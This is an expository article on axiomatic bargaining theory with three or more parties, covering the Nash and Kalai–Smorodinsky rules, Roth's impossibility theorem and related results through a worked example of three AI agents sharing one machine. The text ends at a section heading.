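# Fair and stable bargaining among three or more AI agents: axiomatic solutions and their limits

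## The bargaining problem with three or more parties

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties who can all gain from an agreement divide the gain, or how they ought to divide it. A firm and a union face this problem, as do states drafting a treaty and AI agents that must share one computer. Usually the parties would all prefer any of many possible agreements to none, but they disagree about which to sign. The mathematician John Nash gave the subject its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which reduced a negotiation to a set of numbers, listed a few conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, and proved that only one outcome meets them all. Economists call such conditions axioms and this method the axiomatic approach.

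Nash's result for two parties extends easily to three or more, but several later results do not, and a third party creates possibilities that don't exist with only two. Defining the two-party terms so that they work for any number of parties helps show where the difficulties come from.

### Payoffs, agreement and disagreement

In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) describes how an analyst models a negotiation. The analyst lists every agreement the parties could reach, works out what happens if they reach none, and measures how much each party values each of these outcomes. The analyst then discards the physical description of the outcomes and keeps only the payoffs. This leaves a bargaining problem, which consists of a feasible set, S, and a disagreement point, d. S contains every combination of payoffs the parties could reach by agreement,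 and d is the combination that results if they reach no agreement. With n parties, each combination is a list of n numbers, (x1, …, xn). A rule, also called a "solution", is a function that picks one combination of payoffs from the feasible set of every bargaining problem.

Take three AI agents, A, B and C, that share one machine for a fixed period. Sole use of it for the whole period is worth 60 to A, 30 to B and 20 to C. If they fail to agree, the machine stands idle and each gets 0. The agents cannot pay each other, so all they have to bargain over is machine time. An agent that runs the machine for half the period gets half its value, and so on in proportion. Since the three shares of time cannot add up to more than the whole, the feasible set is

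x1/60 + x2/30 + x3/20 ≤ 1, with no payoff below zero.

If each agent gets a third of the time, the payoffs are (20, 10, 6⅔). If A gets half and B and C get a quarter each, they are (30, 7½, 5). If payments were allowed, in a currency that all three valued at the same rate, the best plan would be for A to run the machine the whole time and pay the others compensation. The three would then bargain over how to divide the total of 60.

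Nash took the meaning of these numbers from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which payoffs describe a party's preferences among gambles. If the whole period is worth 60 to A, half is worth 30 and nothing is worth 0, then A is indifferent between half the period for certain and a fair coin toss for all or nothing. If a party can rank all such gambles consistently, then numbers exist that represent its ranking, and the value of a gamble is the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The ranking leaves the zero point and the unit of the numbers open, so if u represents a party's preferences, au + b does too for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

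Agents can also agree to a gamble. Suppose that each agent had a job that took the whole period and was worthless half done. Splitting the time would give nobody anything, and the only useful outcomes would be (60, 0, 0), (0, 30, 0) and (0, 0, 20). But the agents could draw lots. With a one-in-three chance each, their expected payoffs are again 20, 10 and 6⅔, and by varying the odds they can reach every point of the feasible set above. In general, a lottery between two agreements yields expected payoffs on the straight line joining the two, and the odds decide where on the line. The feasible set therefore contains the whole line between any two of its points, which makes it a convex set. Nash accepted the consequence that a fair bargain may be a draw from which only one party ends up benefiting. The losers have to honour the draw, and the theory assumes that they do.

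The remaining conditions are mostly technical. The feasible set is closed and bounded, so payoffs are limited and a best point exists where a solution needs one. At least one agreement leaves every party better off than disagreement, since otherwise there would be nothing to bargain about. Kıbrıs also assumes free disposal, meaning that the parties can always throw away payoff, down to the disagreement point. *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (Roth, 1979) omits this condition, which affects how bad the failures in its theorem look.

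Two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point count as the same problem, so every rule gives them the same answer. It makes no difference whether A wants the machine for medical research or for advertising. It also makes no difference that C paid for the machine, unless the payment changes what C gets when talks fail. Economists call this assumption welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that it is a standing criticism of the whole approach. If fairness depends on who contributed what, as some people think, these rules leave out relevant information.

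### Three requirements on a rule

Three axioms appear in almost every part of the theory.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no party could do better without another doing worse. This is desirable because any other outcome wastes a gain that some party could have had at no one else's expense. In the machine example, (20, 10, 0) is not Pareto optimal because a third of the period goes unused. Weak Pareto optimality requires only that no change would make every party better off at once. The two conditions pick out the same outcomes in the machine example, but they can differ in other cases. Suppose A had work for only half the period, so that its payoff could never exceed 30. The outcome (30, 10, 0) would then leave a sixth of the period idle, which C could use. But no change could make all three better off, since A already has its maximum payoff. The outcome is therefore weakly Pareto optimal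 but not Pareto optimal.

Symmetry requires that parties in identical positions receive identical payoffs, because nothing in the problem gives a reason to favour any of them. The axiom does not account for how many people each party represents. If one agent acts for a city and another for a single resident, it is debatable whether treating the two agents equally amounts to equality.

Scale invariance requires that the outcome not depend on the zero point or units used for each party's utility, since those choices are arbitrary. Formally, if we replace each party's utility xi with ai·xi + bi, where ai is positive, the utilities the rule selects must change by the same formula.

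Together these three axioms determine the solution to the machine example. Dividing A's payoffs by 60, B's by 30 and C's by 20 turns the feasible set into y1 + y2 + y3 ≤ 1. The agents' positions are identical in these units, so symmetry requires equal payoffs, and Pareto optimality requires that the payoffs sum to 1, which uses all of the machine's time. Each agent therefore gets ⅓. In the original units the payoffs are (20, 10, 6⅔), which corresponds to equal time on the machine.

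Most feasible sets cannot be made symmetric by any choice of units. For those sets, the three axioms do not determine a solution, and the well-known rules differ in what they add. Someone who reads 60, 30 and 20 as comparable amounts of benefit may also object that equal time gives A three times C's gain. Under scale invariance that objection is meaningless, because A's units cannot be compared with C's. Those who think such comparisons are meaningful have a reason to drop scale invariance, which the equal-gains rule does not satisfy. Kıbrıs notes more generally that an axiom may suit one application and not another.

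### What a third party changes

With two parties, the only possible groups are each party alone and both together. With three, there are also three pairs, any of which might prefer a private deal to the common one. Among n parties, there are 2ⁿ − n − 2 groups that contain more than one party but not all of them, which is 3 groups for three parties and 1,012 for ten.

A refusal also does more damage. If every party must consent, C can block gains of 60 and 30 although its own stake is at most 20. Refusal also becomes more likely as the number of parties grows. If each party accepts a sensible proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, two parties reach agreement about 90 per cent of the time, and ten parties only about 60 per cent.

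When two parties are on the edge of the feasible set, what one concedes goes to the other. With three, a concession can go to either of the other two or be split between them. If A gives up a tenth of the period, worth 6 to it, the time may bring B a gain of 3, C a gain of 2, or a smaller gain to each. So a rule has to settle the division between B and C as well as A's share. Two parties can also be in direct conflict while the third gets its best possible payoff whatever they decide. If a new option then brings the third party into the conflict, an even division may leave it worse off, although the feasible set has grown. Roth built his impossibility theorem on a case of this kind.

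### Pure bargaining and coalition games

Whether pairs of parties matter depends on what they can do by themselves. In pure bargaining they can do nothing, because everybody gets the disagreement payoff unless everybody agrees. Roth's *Axiomatic Models of Bargaining* (1979) describes this as each party having a veto over every outcome except disagreement. Hart, in *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining*, calls this the straightforward extension of Nash's problem to n persons and contrasts it with coalitional bargaining, where the analyst specifies a separate feasible set for every coalition, meaning every group of parties that might act together. The grand coalition is the coalition of all the parties.

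Suppose the machine in the example starts only when all three agents enter their passwords. The problem is then one of pure bargaining, and equal time is a tenable agreement. If any two passwords are enough, A and B can exclude C and take half the period each, which raises their payoffs from 20 and 10 to 30 and 15. The feasible set for all three agents and the payoffs if nobody cooperates are the same in both cases. A rule that uses only those two inputs must therefore give the same answer in both, even though A and B have good reason to leave the three-way agreement when two passwords are enough.

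Roth remarks that most two-person cooperative games can be treated as bargaining games, but that with more players bargaining games are only a subclass. Results about pure bargaining among three parties therefore cover a special case, and how special it is depends on the application. A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it is close to pure bargaining, while a research consortium that any member can leave, taking a partner along, is not.

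*Axiomatic Models of Bargaining* still gives several good reasons to begin with the special case in which agreement must be unanimous: many real negotiations require unanimity, unanimous decisions often form one stage of a more complicated process, and the effect of each assumption is easier to see in a simple model. But this simplification can leave out important agreements among smaller groups. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studied agents who cannot communicate and who cooperate because each takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Treutlein modelled this as a bargaining problem but conceded that it is really a coalitional game, since any group that would do better on its own could agree on a compromise without the rest.

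### Three senses of "stable"

People who ask for a stable agreement may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that no single party would rather walk away. This holds if every party gets at least its disagreement payoff, a condition called individual rationality. When agreement must be unanimous, this is nearly a precondition for a deal, because a party that would get less can refuse to sign. Every division of the machine's time meets the condition, since each party gets 0 if the talks fail. But suppose B had an old machine that would be worth 12 to it if the talks failed. The disagreement point would then be (0, 12, 0), and equal thirds would violate the condition because they give B only 10.

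A division may be called stable if no group of agents could make all its members better off by leaving. The divisions that meet this condition make up the core. Under the two-password lock, an equal three-way split is stable against any one agent leaving, but not against any two leaving together.

They may also mean that the outcome survives changes in the problem. Parties rarely bargain just once over something that stays fixed. The machine may be upgraded, a fourth agent may arrive, some options may drop out, or the agents may settle the first week before they discuss the second. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) distinguishes "punctual" axioms, which apply to one problem at a time, from "relational" axioms, which connect a rule's outcomes across different problems. Pareto optimality and individual rationality are punctual. Scale invariance is relational, and so is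 monotonicity, which requires that when the feasible set grows in a specified way, the parties concerned do not lose. Under a rule that is not monotonic, an upgrade to the machine could leave C worse off, and C would then have a reason to oppose the upgrade or insist on keeping the old contract.

### A standard of fairness or a prediction

A rule can serve as a standard for an arbitrator to apply or as a forecast of where bargainers will end up. Within a few lines, Nash both derived what rational parties should expect and described the same point as a fair bargain. In Roth's account of the early literature, Nash meant his solution as the outcome that rational players would anticipate, while Howard Raiffa, who proposed an alternative a few years later, meant his as a guide for an impartial arbiter.

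An axiom needs a different defence depending on whether it is read as a standard or as a forecast. As a standard, Pareto optimality means that an arbitrator should not waste any of the available gains. As a forecast, it is the empirical claim that negotiators never settle for less than the best available deal, which could easily be false, for instance if they conceal what they want. If the parties in an experiment reach a different outcome from the one a rule selects, that is evidence against the rule as a forecast but not as a standard.

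To support using a rule as a forecast, economists look for procedures of offers and replies in which self-interested parties would reach that rule's outcome. This research is called the Nash programme, and Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, counted 69 papers in it since 2006. His survey includes procedures that lead to the Nash rule (maximise the product of the gains), others that lead to its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and others that lead to neither. A forecast therefore needs information about how the parties bargain as well as what they bargain over. The case for using the rules as forecasts is even weaker with more than two parties. Rasmusen (2020) observes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash's axioms extend to n players, but no strategic model of n-person bargaining has become standard. For three or more parties, the axiomatic rules are therefore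 easier to defend as standards for judging agreements than as forecasts.

Software agents narrow the gap somewhat, because a designer can build a rule into the agents or the platform where they meet, so that they reach the rule's outcome automatically. But this works only while the agents have no better option elsewhere. Serrano reports a result by Akira Okada on bargaining in which players may form coalitions. The Nash rule's outcome arises in equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its own strategy, if and only if no coalition could improve on that outcome for its members.

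## Maximising the product of gains: the Nash rule

To cover problems that no change of units can make symmetric, Nash added a fourth axiom to Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, and the four together leave a single rule. To apply it, take what each party would get under an agreement, subtract what it would get if talks failed, and multiply the gains together. The Nash rule picks the agreement with the largest product:

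maximise (x1 − d1) × (x2 − d2) × … × (xn − dn), over all x in S that give no party less than its disagreement payoff.

An agreement that leaves even one party without a gain has a product of zero, so the rule never selects it when everyone could gain. Two agreements cannot tie for the largest product, because a coin toss between them would be a feasible agreement with a larger product.

In the machine example, let a, b and c be the agents' shares of the period. Their gains are 60a, 30b and 20c, and the product is 36,000 × abc. Since the shares add up to 1, abc is largest when they are equal, so each agent again gets a third of the time. The payoffs are (20, 10, 6⅔), and their product is about 1,333. Giving half the period to A and a quarter each to B and C yields 1,125. The values 60, 30 and 20 affect the size of the product but not the division of time that maximises it.

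The disagreement point does affect the division. Suppose again that B has an old machine worth 12 to it if talks fail. B needs two fifths of the period on the shared machine to match that. The Nash rule gives B those two fifths and then divides the remaining three fifths equally, so the payoffs are (12, 18, 4). An agent gains from a better fallback for itself or a worse one for the others, which is why threats that move the disagreement point can benefit the agent making them.

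### The fourth axiom and the proof

The fourth axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short. If a rule picks x from a feasible set, it must still pick x after other options are removed, provided the disagreement point stays the same.

The Nash rule satisfies all four axioms. Raising one party's payoff without lowering another's raises the product, so the agreement with the largest product is Pareto optimal. If the parties' positions are identical, swapping their payoffs leaves the product unchanged, and since only one agreement has the largest product, it must give them equal payoffs. Changing one party's units multiplies every product by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. The agreement with the largest product still has the largest product when other options are removed.

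Proving that no other rule satisfies them takes more work. For any problem, let x* be the agreement with the largest product of gains. By scale invariance, we can replace each party's payoff xi with yi = (xi − di)/(xi* − di), so that its disagreement payoff is 0 and its payoff at x* is 1. The disagreement point is now (0, …, 0), x* is (1, …, 1), and the largest product is 1.

In these units, no feasible agreement has payoffs that sum to more than n. Suppose that three parties could reach (4, 0, 0), which sums to 4. A lottery with a 90 per cent chance of (1, 1, 1) and a 10 per cent chance of (4, 0, 0) has expected payoffs (1.3, 0.9, 0.9), whose product is 1.053. That is impossible, because the largest product is 1. The same argument excludes every y whose payoffs sum to more than n. A lottery that yields y with a small probability t, and (1, …, 1) otherwise, gives party i an expected payoff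 of 1 + t(yi − 1). The product of these payoffs is

1 + t × [(y1 − 1) + … + (yn − 1)] + terms in t² and higher powers.

The bracket is positive, and for small enough t the later terms cannot cancel it, so the product would exceed 1. The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the plane where payoffs sum to n.

Let T be a larger set containing every list of payoffs that sum to at most n, with each payoff no lower than a common floor. The floor is low enough for T to include the whole feasible set. The parties' positions in T are identical, so symmetry requires equal payoffs, and Pareto optimality requires that they sum to n. Any rule that satisfies both must therefore pick (1, …, 1) from T. Removing the lists that the parties cannot reach leaves the feasible set, which still contains (1, …, 1), so by independence the rule must still pick it. In the original units, that point is x*.

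Nash proved this for two parties, enclosing the feasible set in a square with one side on the line where the payoffs sum to 2. Kıbrıs writes the proof with sums over all parties, and no step depends on their number.

The proof applies symmetry and Pareto optimality only to T, and the parties may be unable to reach most of the outcomes in T. Independence then extends the solution from T to the actual problem, so anyone who accepts the other three axioms but rejects the Nash rule must also reject independence.

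Giving up symmetry instead leads to weighted Nash rules, which raise each party's gain to a power, its weight, before multiplying. Kıbrıs interprets these weights as bargaining power. In the machine example, each party's share of the time equals its weight, so weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ give A half the period and B and C a quarter each. An arbitrator could give A more weight if it acted for more people than B or C did, but the axioms do not determine the weights.

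### A trade of percentage gains

The largest product is also the largest sum of logarithms, which makes it easy to see what the rule trades off. Let λi be the amount of the shared resource that one more unit of payoff for party i uses up. In the machine example λ is 1/60 of the period for A, 1/30 for B and 1/20 for C. Moving a small amount ε of the resource from party j to party i raises i's payoff by ε/λi and lowers j's by ε/λj. The sum of logarithms changes by about

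ε/[λi(xi − di)] − ε/[λj(xj − dj)].

At the maximum, no such move in either direction can raise the product, so this difference is zero for every pair of parties. Hence λi(xi − di) is the same for every party, which means their gains are equal once each is weighted by how much it reduces what the others can gain. For the machine, 20/60, 10/30 and 6⅔/20 all equal one third.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, describe the same condition in percentages. A transfer between two parties is an improvement if it raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. If A has half the period and B and C have a quarter each, the payoffs are (30, 7½, 5). When a tenth of the period moves from A to C, A loses 6 out of 30, or 20 per cent, and C gains 2 on top of 5, or 40 per cent. The transfer is therefore an improvement under the Nash rule, although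 it lowers the sum of the payoffs by 4. At equal thirds, the same transfer would lower A's gain by 30 per cent and raise C's by 30 per cent, so it would not be an improvement. In general, if the parties move from the Nash outcome to any other feasible agreement, the percentage changes in their gains sum to zero or less. Engineers who use this criterion to share network capacity call it proportional fairness.

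Baek and Farias applied the Nash rule to the losses that groups incur during learning. A trial that looks for the right dose of a drug must sometimes give patients a dose that turns out to be inferior, but what it learns from one group of patients can reduce the need to experiment on another. Baek and Farias proved that, under broad conditions, policies that minimise the total loss assign the experimentation to whichever group loses least from it. At least one group then gets no benefit from the shared information, so the product of gains is zero. They also constructed policies that attain the Nash outcome. In a case study on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, these policies spread the benefit more evenly across races and age groups, with a small increase in total loss.

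The Nash rule counts gains in percentages, which works against cautious parties. Suppose C values a share c of the period at 20√c, so that a quarter of the period for certain is as good to it as an even chance of the whole. The product is now largest when A and B get two fifths each and C gets one fifth. The first slice of time gives C much of what it wants, and further slices add little in percentage terms. Kıbrıs reports that in two-party bargaining, a party's payoff under the Nash rule rises as its opponent becomes more averse to risk. This is plausible as a forecast, since people who fear a breakdown tend to settle for less, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness.

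### Should options that nobody chose matter?

Suppose a new regulation limits A to half the machine's time, so that x1 ≤ 30. A's best case falls from 60 to 30, but the Nash outcome stays at (20, 10, 6⅔) because the division into equal thirds is still available. The outcome would also stay the same if the limit were a third of the time, although A would then be getting its best case while B and C each got a third of theirs. The outcome changes only if the limit is below a third.

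Nash defended this result by imagining that the parties bind themselves. If they agree that equal time is fair when every bargain is available, they should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the others. That promise leaves them with the smaller feasible set, and it would be odd if keeping it changed what was fair. Independence also has a practical advantage. Adding an option changes the outcome only if that option is chosen, so the parties have no reason to argue over whether to list far-fetched options that would not be chosen.

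Independence is open to objection because the regulation restricts only A. Before the regulation, each agent gave up two thirds of its best case. Afterwards A gives up one third while B and C still give up two thirds, so they can complain that they are now making larger concessions than A. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised this kind of objection in 1957, and Nash had expressed his own misgivings in 1953. In *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Thomson prefers the name "contraction independence" because calling the lost options irrelevant prejudges the dispute.

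The strength of the objection depends on whether a party's best case should affect its share. A's best case was to run the machine alone. B and C would never have signed that agreement, so it is not obvious why ruling it out should reduce A's share. But best cases also provide one of the few measures of sacrifice that do not depend on anyone's units of utility, so those who want to use them have a reason to limit the axiom.

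Nakamura's *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (2025) does this by requiring independence only when every party's best case stays the same. The axiom then no longer covers the limit on A, so the outcome may change. Combined with standard axioms, the weaker requirement admits a family of rules. Each rule divides every party's payoff by that party's best case and multiplies the results, with weights that can vary from one agreement to the next. The Nash rule lies at one end of the family and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which makes gains proportional to best cases, at the other. If one accepts the other axioms, the choice between these two best-known rules therefore depends largely on how broadly independence should apply. The Nash rule can also be justified without the independence axiom, since Terje Lensberg derived it in 1988 from a requirement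 of consistency when a deal is settled in parts.

### Strict gains in place of Pareto optimality

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's theorem still holds if Pareto optimality is replaced with strong individual rationality, which requires that every party get strictly more than its disagreement payoff. This avoids assuming that bargainers will reach a Pareto-optimal agreement, which is open to doubt.

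To see why, suppose a rule gave each agent the machine for a sixth of the period and left it idle for the other half, with payoffs of (10, 5, 3⅓). Now suppose the machine is available for only half the period. The old outcome is still feasible, so independence requires the rule to pick it again. But the new feasible set is the old one with every payoff halved, which amounts to a change of units, so scale invariance requires the rule to pick (5, 2½, 1⅔) instead, and no rule can satisfy both axioms. In the general proof, which works for any number of parties, Roth shrinks each party's payoffs by a separate factor, chosen so that the payoffs from a better agreement become equal to those from the wasteful one.

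Strict gains matter here because shrinking a payoff of zero leaves it at zero. A rule that always picked disagreement would satisfy symmetry, scale invariance and independence, and nobody would do worse than under disagreement. Roth notes that if the requirement is merely that no party loses, this rule and the Nash rule are the only two that satisfy the axioms.

The result makes it harder to repair the Nash rule as a prediction of behaviour. If bargainers always gain something but sometimes waste part of the possible gains, their behaviour must violate independence or scale invariance, so a theorist cannot account for it by dropping Pareto optimality and keeping the other axioms.

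### When the parties cannot draw lots

The proof relied on lotteries, which are sometimes impossible or forbidden. Suppose two parties can reach gains of (1, ½), (½, 1) or any outcome that is worse for both than one of these, but cannot toss a coin to choose between them. Both agreements have a product of ½, so the Nash rule picks both. The independence axiom must then be restated for rules that can pick more than one outcome.

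Economists usually use the version that Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1959. If a rule picks an outcome from a large set, it must also pick that outcome from any smaller set within it that contains the outcome. And if the rule picks several outcomes from the smaller set, it must keep all of them or none when the set grows. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, object to the second requirement. Suppose an arbitrator accepts both an equal agreement with low payoffs and an unequal one with a high total, because neither is clearly better. A new agreement then becomes available that is better for everyone than the equal one but still not comparable with the unequal one. It would be sensible to drop the old equal agreement and keep the unequal one, but Arrow's axiom forbids this.

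Nakada and Nakamura replace the axiom with weaker conditions that allow this response. Together with efficiency, scale invariance and continuity, these lead to what they call coarse Nash solutions. Such a rule accepts every agreement that no other feasible agreement improves on, and it judges improvement by the changes in the logarithms of the payoffs. The arbitrator has some freedom over which changes count as improvements, within three limits:

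- a change that benefits everyone must count;
- a change that benefits no one must not;
- two improvements in a row must add up to an improvement.

This gives a weighted Nash rule at one extreme and, at the other, a rule that accepts every weakly Pareto optimal agreement. In between, an arbitrator might prefer one agreement to another only if everyone gains more or the product is more than 10 per cent larger. For the shared machine, this arbitrator would accept a division into 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time, since the maximum product of 1,333 is less than 10 per cent larger than its product of 1,296, but would reject a division into 50, 25 and 25 per cent.

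If the rule also treats the parties alike, the acceptable agreements always include the ordinary Nash outcome. Weakening independence in this way therefore gives no reason to abandon that outcome, but makes it one of several acceptable agreements. Parties who need a single contract would still have to bargain over which one to sign.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, makes the more basic criticism that an arbitrator who follows the Nash rule does not choose rationally. If the two parties above can toss a coin after all, the toss has expected payoffs of (¾, ¾), with a product of 0.5625, so the Nash rule now picks it over both of the agreements it combines. But in expected-utility theory, the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, and an average cannot exceed both, so no arbitrator with consistent preferences over gambles could strictly prefer the toss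 to each outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same problem.

Peitler proposes the relative utilitarian rule, which divides each party's payoff by its best-case payoff and maximises the sum. He proves that, for any number of parties, this is the only rule that satisfies his rationality conditions, standard axioms and the weak form of independence. He argues that fairness requires equal consideration, not equal prospects, in reply to the objection that tossing a coin is fairer than handing a prize to one party. People may value a public toss because they like the procedure, or because it breaks a tie or restrains a biased arbitrator. Peitler sees little reason to prefer a toss that an unbiased arbitrator makes in secret.

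His rule does badly on the shared machine, however. Each agent's payoff divided by its best case is its share of the time, so the sum is 1 however the agents divide the period, and the rule ranks equal thirds no higher than giving A the whole period. If the regulation then limits A to half the period, A's best case halves, each hour of its time counts double in the sum, and the rule gives A the full half. The limit therefore strengthens A's claim, although B and C thought it should weaken it.

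The criticism also assumes that a fair agreement must be the favourite of a single rational chooser. That is reasonable for an arbitrator with their own preferences about the outcome. It is less compelling when each party holds a veto, because a compromise can be acceptable to all of them without being anyone's first choice, and a party that gains nothing from an agreement has no reason to sign it. Peitler's own bargaining procedure, which is meant to lead self-interested parties to the relative utilitarian outcome, reaches only outcomes that make every party strictly better off than disagreement.

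### Finding the Nash outcome by machine

A planner who knows every payoff can compute the Nash outcome directly. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) includes a solver that finds the outcomes with the largest sum and the largest product of the group's payoffs, as a comparison for agents that negotiate turn by turn. On the shared machine, maximising the sum would give A the whole period, while maximising the product would give each agent a third. The solver multiplies payoffs rather than gains, so its largest-product outcome matches the Nash rule only when every party's disagreement payoff is zero.

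Real negotiations rarely come with a full description of the feasible set. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) presents an AI mediator for such cases. It takes in each party's fallback, constraints and preferences and generates a proposed list of payoffs by diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. A model that learns from records of human negotiations also learns to stop early and leave gains unused, as people do. In the last steps of diffusion, a correction pushes the proposal towards a larger product of gains and penalises any payoff below a party's fallback.

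Every proposal gave each party at least its fallback. On artificial problems with known solutions, the mediator scored 99.45 per cent on a measure of closeness to the Nash outcome. On two collections of human negotiations, it scored 88.67 per cent for Deal or No Deal, where people divide a few items, and 54.24 per cent for CaSiNo, where they bargain over camping supplies. These scores were 20 to 60 percentage points higher than those of models without the correction. But the CaSiNo score is still low, and both collections cover only two-person talks, so they do not test how well the mediator would handle three parties.

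## Proportional gains, equal gains and Roth's impossibility theorem

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as the feasible set allows. This removes the imbalance that B and C could complain of under the Nash rule when a regulation limited A to half of the machine's time.

The rule works from the ideal point m, which lists the best payoff each party could get without pushing another below its disagreement payoff. It picks

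xi = di + t × (mi − di) for every party i, with the largest t that keeps x in S.

This is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. The parties can rarely reach the ideal point, because it would give all of them their best cases at once.

Without the regulation, the ideal point is (60, 30, 20) and the outcome is (20, 10, 6⅔), the same as under the Nash rule. With it, the ideal point is (30, 30, 20). To get a fraction t of its best case, A needs t/2 of the period, while B and C need t each. These shares add up to the whole period when t is 0.4, so the payoffs are (12, 12, 8). A's share of the time falls from a third to a fifth, while B's and C's rise to two fifths each.

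An agent's fallback affects the ideal point as well as the disagreement point. If B can fall back on its old machine, at most three fifths of the period is left for the others, so A can get at most 36 and C at most 12. Each agent then gains a third of its maximum possible gain, and the payoffs are (12, 18, 4), again the same as under the Nash rule.

Raiffa suggested the rule for two parties in 1953. Roth notes that H. W. Crott proposed it again in 1971 based on experimental results, and that a 1976 Russian paper credited it to the game theorist Germeier.

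Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, defends the use of best cases on psychological grounds. Negotiators' aspirations affect how much they demand and concede, and each party's aspirations matter relative to the others'. If a regulation limited all three agents to half the period, every best case would halve, nobody's relative position would change, and the rule would still pick equal thirds. Because this argument is about how people bargain, it supports the rule more as a prediction of what they will agree to than as a standard for what they should agree to.

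The two rules also give different shares to a cautious party. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) includes a two-party problem that amounts to dividing one unit when one party values its share at the square root of its size. The Nash rule gives that cautious party a third of the unit, and the paper calculates that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 0.382. With three parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can give the cautious party less than the Nash rule does. When C values a share c of the machine's time at 20√c, C gets a fifth of the period under the Nash rule but only about 17 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because that is enough to give C 41 per cent of its best case, the same fraction as the other parties.

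### The monotonicity axiom and the two-party theorem

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom, which requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows and the other party's best case stays the same. They proved that, for two parties, only one rule satisfies this axiom together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. Roth pointed out that their proof needs only a weaker axiom, restricted monotonicity, which requires that nobody lose when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same.

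The Nash rule violates even the weaker axiom. In a two-party example, with payoffs measured as fractions of each party's best case, the parties can reach (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0), (0, 1) and any mixture of these. The Nash rule picks (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) also becomes available, the Nash rule picks that instead, because the product of the payoffs rises from 0.5625 to 0.7. The second party's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7, although the parties have only gained options and neither best case has changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises both payoffs from 0.75 to about 0.77.

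The proof uses units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (t, t) for some t. The smaller set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (t, t) is symmetric between the parties, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must pick (t, t) from it. The full feasible set contains this smaller set and has the same ideal point, so restricted monotonicity guarantees both parties at least t. Since (t, t) is Pareto optimal in the full set, neither can get more.

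That last step works only for two parties. Suppose the first party could have more than t while the second stayed at t. Mixing in a small chance of the second party's best case would raise the second above t and still leave the first above t, which contradicts t being the largest common fraction. With three parties, one may be able to get more than t but have no way to pass the surplus on.

### Roth's theorem

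Suppose A and B take turns on a machine, and C sells the electricity it uses. Measure every payoff as a fraction of that party's best case. If A runs the machine for the whole period, the payoffs to A, B and C are (1, 0, 1), and if B does, they are (0, 1, 1). If nobody runs it, they are (0, 0, 0), which is also the disagreement point. The feasible set S consists of these three points and all mixtures of them. C's payoff is always the sum of A's and B's, because C earns from every hour that either of them runs the machine.

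Suppose a second machine with its own solar panels becomes available, so that A and B could both work full-time while C sells nothing. This adds the payoffs (1, 1, 0). If the parties can mix the options and throw payoff away, the feasible set becomes T, which contains every list of non-negative payoffs in which no payoff exceeds 1 and the total is at most 2.

Roth used these two sets to prove that, with three or more parties, no rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity. The proof takes three steps:

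1. The Pareto optimal outcomes in S are those in which the machine never stands idle. C gets 1 in all of them, so a Pareto optimal rule must give C a payoff of 1.
2. In T the parties' positions are identical, so symmetry requires equal payoffs. Pareto optimality requires a total of 2, so each party gets ⅔.
3. T contains S, and the ideal point is (1, 1, 1) in both. Restricted monotonicity therefore requires that C get at least 1 in T, but C gets only ⅔.

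With n parties, the same construction gives conflicting payoffs of 1 and (n − 1)/n. The gap between them shrinks as n grows, and for ten parties the payoffs are 1 and 0.9, but it never disappears. The proof does not use scale invariance, so giving up that axiom does not remove the impossibility.

*The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2015) shows that giving up symmetry does not help either, so an arbitrator who gives some parties more weight than others runs into the same conflict. We can see this by changing who sells the electricity. When C sells it, Pareto optimality guarantees C a payoff of 1. Likewise, B is guaranteed 1 when B sells it and A and C take turns, and A is guaranteed 1 when A sells it. T contains all three of these feasible sets and has the same ideal point as each, so a monotone rule would have to give every party 1 in T. That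 makes a total of 3, when only 2 is possible.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is symmetric and satisfies restricted monotonicity for any number of parties, so it must fail Pareto optimality in some problems. S is one of them. The rule requires three equal payoffs there, but C's payoff is the sum of the other two, so all three must be zero. The rule therefore picks (0, 0, 0) and leaves the machine idle, although (½, ½, 1) would be better for everyone.

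### Four ways to repair the rule

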